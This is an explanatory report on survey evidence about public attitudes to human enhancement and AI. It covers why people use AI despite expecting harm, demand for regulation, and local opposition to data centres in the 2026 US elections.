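| Share of US adults, 2016 | Gene editing for babies | Brain chips | Synthetic blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would want it | 48% | 32% | 35% |
| Expect use before the effects are understood | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| Expect more inequality because only the wealthy could get it | 70% | 73% | 70% |
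| Expect people who have it to feel superior | 53% | 71% | 63% |
| Consider it morally unacceptable | 30% | 37% | 35% |

Safety fears may still make people less willing to accept each of the three. But something else must make gene editing more attractive, and the most obvious explanation is its medical purpose.

### Wealth and companies

Many people also fear that enhancement will mainly benefit the rich, but this fear has the same limitation as an explanation. It was almost as common for gene editing as for brain chips, though far more people wanted gene editing. Funk and colleagues also found few differences in attitudes between income groups. If people rejected enhancement mainly because they expected to be left out, those with the least money should have been clearly more negative.

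People may worry more about what enhancement would do to relations between those who have it and those who don't. In the table above, the technologies that more people expected to make users feel superior were less popular, though with only three technologies this could easily be a coincidence. In 2021, 70% of Americans thought brain chips would go too far in eliminating natural differences between people, and 57% thought the chips would widen the gap between richer and poorer Americans.

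Direct evidence on corporate distrust is scarce. The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025) reports a YouGov poll in which four in five voters had at least some concerns about the future of embryo screening. It also says very few Americans want Silicon Valley to "hack" reproduction. The centre, a Washington think tank, argues for regulating the industry, and "hack" is a negative way to describe helping people choose embryos.

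People can have concerns about a technology and still support it. In the survey by Harvard Medical School, nearly everyone expressed concerns about embryo screening, yet about three-quarters supported using it to screen for health risks. In 2021, majorities of Americans also thought the creators of each enhancement should have at least a minor role in setting standards for its use.

As with AI, it is hard to know whether people distrust Neuralink because it makes brain chips or distrust brain chips because of who makes them. It would be easier to tell with an experiment that varied only the owner.

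### Mind uploading and science fiction

In 2018 the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues published a series of experiments on mind uploading. Participants read a story about a scientist who transfers his mind out of his body, then judged how acceptable this was. The experimenters varied details such as where the mind went.

People more familiar with science fiction tended to approve of mind uploading, while those who valued purity or were more sensitive to sexual disgust tended to condemn it. Nobody can upload a mind, so these reactions can't come from experience with the technology. The story participants read was about one scientist, which gave them little reason to think about prices or corporate profits. The results suggest that some people object to changing the relationship between mind and body even when the usual practical worries are largely absent.

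They are also evidence against the simple claim that science fiction makes people reject new technology. If stories about sinister machines and failed experiments generally had that effect, science fiction fans should have opposed uploading more than other people did.

But this correlation, like those between watching robot films and fearing robots, could reflect the influence of science fiction, the tastes of its fans, or both. The genre also includes hopeful stories, so the result doesn't contradict cultivation theory.

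The keenest viewers in Young and Carpenter's study were more opposed to autonomous weapons, while Laakasuo's science fiction fans were more favourable to uploading. Perhaps fiction more often presents uploading as a way to escape death and armed robots as deadly. Or perhaps fans are more used to thinking about strange technologies, and judge each one differently.

### Pessimism compared with moral objections

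No survey described here asked the same people about both their country's future and enhancement, so the effect of societal pessimism remains uncertain. The evidence about technological optimism is better. In 2014, 59% of Americans expected technology to make life better and 72% said they would refuse a brain implant, so at least 31% were optimistic about technology but unwilling to have an implant.

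Changes over time also fit poorly with pessimism as the main cause of attitudes toward enhancement. Americans' hopes for their economy fell steeply between 2010 and 2018, but Americans were as interested in gene editing for their babies in 2021 as in 2016. Support for IVF grew in the 1970s, a decade of political scandal and high inflation in which Americans lost much of their trust in government.

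People are also uneasy about enhancements that have existed for decades, which they can judge without predicting the future. In 2016, 61% of Americans said people were too quick to have cosmetic procedures for unimportant reasons, and 34% thought elective cosmetic surgery took technology too far.

Moral and religious objections have stronger support, because people cite them in their own explanations and they predict large differences in willingness. Still, some of these objections may express a feeling. A person repulsed by the thought of a chip in the brain might call it unnatural because that is the easiest reason to give. People who choose "meddling with nature" may also be thinking of unforeseen side effects, which is as much a worry about safety as a moral belief.

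Pessimism could affect these judgements indirectly. People who expect society to become more unequal have more reason to fear that the rich will pay to make their children smarter, and those who expect regulators to fail have more reason to fear unsafe implants. But even someone who fears unsafe implants might welcome one that helped a paralysed relative walk.

### Whether opinion has followed opinion on AI

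Between 2021 and 2024, the share of Europeans expecting a positive effect from brain enhancement rose by two percentage points, while the share expecting one from AI fell by six. Changes in the interview method make both figures uncertain, but they probably affected answers about both technologies in similar ways, so the eight-point difference between the trends is more reliable than either trend alone.

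In the United States, interest in brain chips fell before ChatGPT was released and before concern about AI jumped. Pew Research Center's two surveys on human enhancement can't show whether the increased concern later affected attitudes to implants. When Neuralink announced its first human implant, Pew looked back at its 2021 results.

Some of the groups that are wary of AI are also wary of brain chips. In 2021, only 6% of American women thought brain chips would be good for society, compared with 20% of men, and women are also less likely to expect AI to benefit them. Older Americans were clearly more worried about AI than younger ones at the time, but both groups were equally likely, at 54%, to call brain chips a bad idea.

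A medical purpose increases people's acceptance of AI less than it increases their acceptance of implants. In June 2026, Yam and colleagues found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI in healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. People may think that an implant gives a paralysed patient more control, and that an AI doctor takes a decision away from a human.

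## What people do with their doubts

Americans' doubts about AI have not kept them from using it, but those doubts are beginning to limit where companies can build data centers, the large computing sites that AI runs on. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, while the share who were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed. In November 2026, local communities voted on 41 measures about data centers, and the side opposing development won 40.

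People who have doubts about AI may refuse it, either by avoiding it or by wanting it stopped. They may use it reluctantly because they feel unable to avoid it. Or they may support it conditionally, for example if it meets strict safety rules. Polls often don't distinguish between these responses. Someone who wants AI banned and someone who loves chatbots but wants more testing could both say that the government regulates AI too little.

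### Using AI while expecting harm

Pew changed its chatbot question in 2026. It used to ask people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, and now asks everyone whether they use them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have counted as a user in 2024 but might not in 2026, so the new wording probably didn't cause the increase in reported use. Quinnipiac University (2026) also found growth, with the share of Americans who said they had never used AI tools falling from 33% to 27% in a year.

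The age group that uses chatbots most is also the gloomiest about AI, as figures from Gottfried and colleagues show.

| US adults, February 2026 | Use chatbots | Expect AI to affect society negatively |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 48% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 39% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 38% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 35% |

People who use AI more tend to dislike it less, although the findings above could suggest that using AI makes people dislike it. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults and grouped them by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it at most a few times, and heavy users many times or almost every day.

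| US adults, June–July 2026 | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all adults | 21% | 45% | 34% |
| Expect AI to be good for the country | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Expect AI to be bad for the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Say the government regulates AI too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

People who use AI more are more hopeful about it. Young people could use AI more than older people and still be less hopeful, if they are gloomier than older people who use it equally often.

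Still, expecting harm doesn't keep most people from using AI. When the table's rows are combined, about 28% of adults had used AI in the past month and expected it to be bad for the country, while 11% expected harm and had not used it. So roughly seven in ten of those who expected harm had used AI. Not all of them are reluctant users, since a person can enjoy a chatbot and still expect other people to lose their jobs to it.

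Women's use of chatbots also rose despite their doubts. In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots, but by 2026 the gap had narrowed to 3 points, with 50% of men and 47% of women using them. Women remained more negative than men about AI's effect on society and on themselves.

Firm refusal is less common. Pew found that 40% of people who don't use chatbots said they were not at all likely to start within a year. That is about a fifth of all adults, and some of them may simply have no need for one.

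### The technology acceptance model

In the 1980s, the American researcher Fred Davis developed the technology acceptance model to explain why some office workers used new software and others didn't. The model is based on perceived usefulness, the belief that a system would help a person do their job better, and perceived ease of use, the belief that using it would take little effort. Both make people more likely to intend to use the system, and intention leads to use. Ease also affects usefulness, because a tool that takes an hour to operate saves less time than one that takes a minute.

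In 1989, Davis tested whether people's use of a computer program was related to how useful and how easy to use they believed it was. The tests covered 152 users and four programs. Belief in a program's usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with current use in one study and 0.85 with expected use in another. The correlations for ease of use were 0.45 and 0.59, and ease seemed to matter mainly because it made programs more useful.

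Both beliefs are about what a technology does for the person using it. The model leaves out whether the technology is good for society, so it predicts that a person who expects AI to cause mass unemployment will still use a chatbot that writes good emails.

Pew's results broadly fit this, since most chatbot users say chatbots make them more productive. Among all adults, 35% of men and 25% of women said so, and 27% of men and 20% of women used chatbots every day. Among people who didn't use chatbots, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third said they didn't know how. Usefulness seems to matter more than ease here too, if people who lack interest mean that they see no use for a chatbot.

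Pew asked non-users about only five reasons: lack of interest, privacy, inaccuracy, not knowing how, and fear of being judged. It didn't ask about disapproval of what AI does to society, so the survey couldn't show how many people refuse on principle. Privacy was one of the most common major reasons, and it doesn't fit well under usefulness or ease. People may also call a product useful because they already use it, which would make the model look more successful than it is.

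### Pressure, built-in AI and the fear of falling behind

The original model assumes that people can choose. In 2000, Viswanath Venkatesh and Davis found that other people's expectations directly affected workers' intentions to use a system when it was compulsory, but not when it was voluntary. If employers and schools require AI, use could grow even among people who find it useless.

In the UK and the US, two in three people who distrusted AI felt it was being forced on them, according to a November 2025 poll on trust in AI in five countries by the public relations firm Edelman. Its chief executive, Richard Edelman, reports this in *Trust is the missing ingredient in the AI boom* (2025) while discussing employees, so the finding probably reflects pressure at work more than AI in consumer products. It also doesn't show how many of these people gave in and used AI.

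Compulsion is a poor explanation for most of the recent growth, however. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans using AI for school or work projects rose only from 24% to 27% between April 2025 and March 2026. The share using it to research topics they were curious about, which few bosses require, rose from 37% to 51%. Edelman also reports that nearly two-thirds of people who manage others regularly use AI, compared with one in four non-managers. If orders from bosses were the main cause, we might expect non-managers to use it more, although managers have bosses too and their jobs may suit AI better.

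Some of the growth in research may come from AI that people didn't ask for. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and 60% of American adults told Pew that they read them, so at least 11% must read them without using a chatbot. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had.

Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), based on a February survey of 1,741 voters, found resentment among people who avoided AI or didn't use it. Many complained, in their own words, that companies had built AI into search engines and other products without giving them a choice. One woman had changed her search engine and email provider to get away from it, while others reluctantly kept using Google and complained about it. The polling firm doesn't give percentages for refusal or reluctant use.

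Built-in AI can't explain much of the growth in chatbot use. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, which people mostly have to open for themselves, so no more than about 5% used only other chatbots. Many ChatGPT users don't seem fond of it. In the same month, 23% of voters told Change Research they had a favourable view of ChatGPT, and 34% had an unfavourable one. Voters and adults aren't quite the same population, but it looks as though at least nearly half of ChatGPT's users would not say they liked it. Only 15% of voters had a favourable view of OpenAI, the company that makes it.

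Fear of falling behind could also make doubters use AI, but there is little evidence that it does. In Edelman's poll, 65% of the poorest quarter of Americans expected generative AI to leave them behind. If that fear led people to use chatbots, poorer Americans should use them a lot, but Pew found that 41% of people on lower incomes used them, compared with 66% on upper incomes. Perhaps poorer people expect to be left behind partly because they don't use AI, or have jobs in which it is little help. Fear may still push some workers towards AI, but apparently fewer than reassurance would. Edelman found that 21% of employees would be motivated to embrace AI by the threat of losing their jobs, and 50% by growing job security.

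### Whether using AI changes people's minds

Heavy users may be more hopeful because AI has helped them, or they may use it heavily because they were already hopeful. Edelman favours the first explanation, calling personal experience a real benefit and reporting that in most of the countries, trust is nearly 40 points higher among people AI has helped to understand complex ideas. But people who already trust AI are more likely to ask it about complex ideas and to believe its answers. Fewer than 20% of the people who resisted AI reported very negative experiences with it, so such experiences can't explain most of the resistance.

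Interviewing the same people repeatedly could show whether use or opinion changes first. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has suitable data, because 1,241 of its respondents also took part in a survey in February and March. Its report doesn't make that comparison, but it does show that AI use can fall without a clear change in opinion. The share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and daily use fell from 22% to 16%. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. Summer holidays may have reduced use, though daily use also fell among people aged 65 and over, few of whom are students or teachers.

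The share of non-users expecting harm rose from 46% to 54%, while the share fell among both light and heavy users. This could happen without anybody changing their opinion, if people who disliked AI stopped using it and became non-users. That would be evidence that doubt reduces use. But the first survey had only about 200 non-users, so the eight-point rise could easily be chance.

Using AI doesn't reliably make people view it more favorably, and the best evidence comes from young adults. Gallup notes that Gen Z adults, now in their late teens and twenties, have become more negative about AI despite adopting it.

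### Support for rules and a slower pace

Doubters and enthusiasts disagree less about regulation than about AI itself. In the summer survey, non-users were almost twice as likely as heavy users to expect AI to be bad for the country, but only eight points more likely to think the government had done too little to regulate it. Using AI is therefore a weak predictor of whether a person opposes regulation. For example, the Associated Press interviewed a Utah science teacher who regularly uses AI to create assignments and tests but is frustrated that the president won't regulate the companies that make it.

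Demand for regulation may be growing. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the government wasn't doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. In Annenberg's surveys, the share went from 65% to 68% between early spring and summer, which could be chance. Only 8% thought the government had done too much.

These totals combine people who reject AI with people who want it under better control. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) partly separates the two groups. Among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, and some of them may want AI stopped altogether. But 43% of those who expected a very positive effect said the same, and since they can hardly be hostile to AI, their answer shows conditional support.

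Most Americans also seem to want to slow AI's development but not stop it, as CBS News reported in September 2026. In *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question had no option to reject AI entirely, so the eight in ten must include some people who would have chosen it.

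People are clearer about what they want the government to achieve than about which party they trust to do it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so the order of the goals is more informative than the percentages. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

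### Opposition to data centers

Between early spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centers grew much faster than any other attitude Annenberg measured. The share of Americans who opposed them in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Opposition rose by 12.5 points among people interviewed both times, so a change in who answered can't explain the increase. Opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Support among people aged 65 and over fell from 33% to 17%.

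The same people's expectations of AI didn't become more negative in those months. Growing pessimism about AI therefore doesn't explain the growing opposition well, and the opposition seems to have more to do with the data centers themselves. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worry about water, electricity, noise and the amount of land data centers occupy. *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects grew over the past year. In Annenberg's spring survey, 38% expected AI to affect household utility costs negatively and 14% positively.

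Opposition to a local data center is weak evidence that a person rejects AI, since 60% of heavy AI users don't want a new one in their area. People also oppose local construction of other things they rely on, such as power stations and waste plants.

Attitudes to AI and its owners seem to play some part in how people view data centers. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, describes focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal. Participants called data centers "soulless" and said that nobody actually worked in them. Some wondered whether the centers would help companies collect more personal information. When Buchanan's team explained that data centers power GPS and Netflix, participants replied that those services already worked fine.

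On 3 November 2026, voters approved 27 local measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require review of data centers and other developments. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio. Five communities there, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centers outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts.

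Such votes tend to take place where data centers are already controversial, so 40 out of 41 is not a fair measure of national opinion. But large majorities also oppose data centers in polls. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data center construction. In another poll, described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 72% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their community.

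### Whether people vote on AI

Few Americans seem to have chosen a candidate mainly because of AI. In Cygnal's polling after the midterm elections, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

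However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called data centers a major factor. The results probably differ because a voter can name several major factors but only one main reason. Someone who voted mostly on grocery prices could also have cared about a nearby data center.

Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, according to the exit polls. But most Republicans opposed them too, and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A ballot measure lets people vote on data centers without abandoning their party, which may be why opponents won those votes so easily. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, saw little difference between how Democrats and Republicans voted on the measures.

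Several candidates who campaigned against data centers won. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) adds that pro-AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns, struggled to turn their money into victories. One network, Leading the Future, had announced about $100 million in backing.

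Democrats did well enough nationally to win control of Congress, so some of these candidates might have won whatever they said about data centers. A comparison with Democrats in similar states who said little about the subject would better show how much the issue contributed to these results.

Politicians may respond to public opinion even if it decides few votes. As the election approached, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, interpreted this as a response to public resistance, though he hadn't seen their private polling. The Texas governor lost and the Pennsylvania governor won, so changing position didn't guarantee success.

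### Slower adoption or better rules

Edelman argues that fear is slowing the adoption of AI in rich countries. In his firm's poll, 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it, while in China 10% rejected it and 54% embraced it. People's doubts harm them if they avoid a tool that could help them learn or catch a disease early. Americans' discomfort with AI in healthcare makes that harm plausible.

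But the poll measures attitudes, and American use of chatbots grew by half in under two years while attitudes stayed negative. Doubt may have slowed that growth, but Edelman gives no evidence that it did. His firm also benefits if its clients believe that distrust is expensive.

Local bans are more direct evidence of delay, since a company can't build in a town that has forbidden it. But the company may build in another town instead, and Mamo points out that people in some parts of the country want the investment. The effect on AI as a whole depends on how many places pass bans and how quickly companies find other sites.

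The opposite argument is that doubt makes companies and governments fix problems they would otherwise ignore. Doubt may even help adoption, if people accept a technology more readily once they trust the rules. Most Europeans who approved of gene therapy did so on condition that regulators monitored it closely. Edelman's respondents said, by more than five to one, that they would be comfortable letting AI agents handle things like their finances and healthcare if they trusted the technology. But people who trust a technology are almost by definition comfortable using it, and the result doesn't show that new rules would create that trust.

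The evidence that doubt leads to restrictions is stronger than the evidence that those restrictions are good. Nobody has yet shown that places with more sceptical voters end up with safer AI or fairer sharing of the gains. The bans in Ohio may protect local water supplies and keep neighbourhoods quiet, but they do little to keep AI under human control or to protect workers, the two goals most Americans wanted the government to prioritize. Town voters can refuse a building permit far more easily than they can regulate a company in California. Mamo mentioned training for workers and rules on AI-related layoffs, but said it would be hard to prove that AI had caused a particular job loss. He didn't think policymakers had "a robust policy response" to workers' fears yet.
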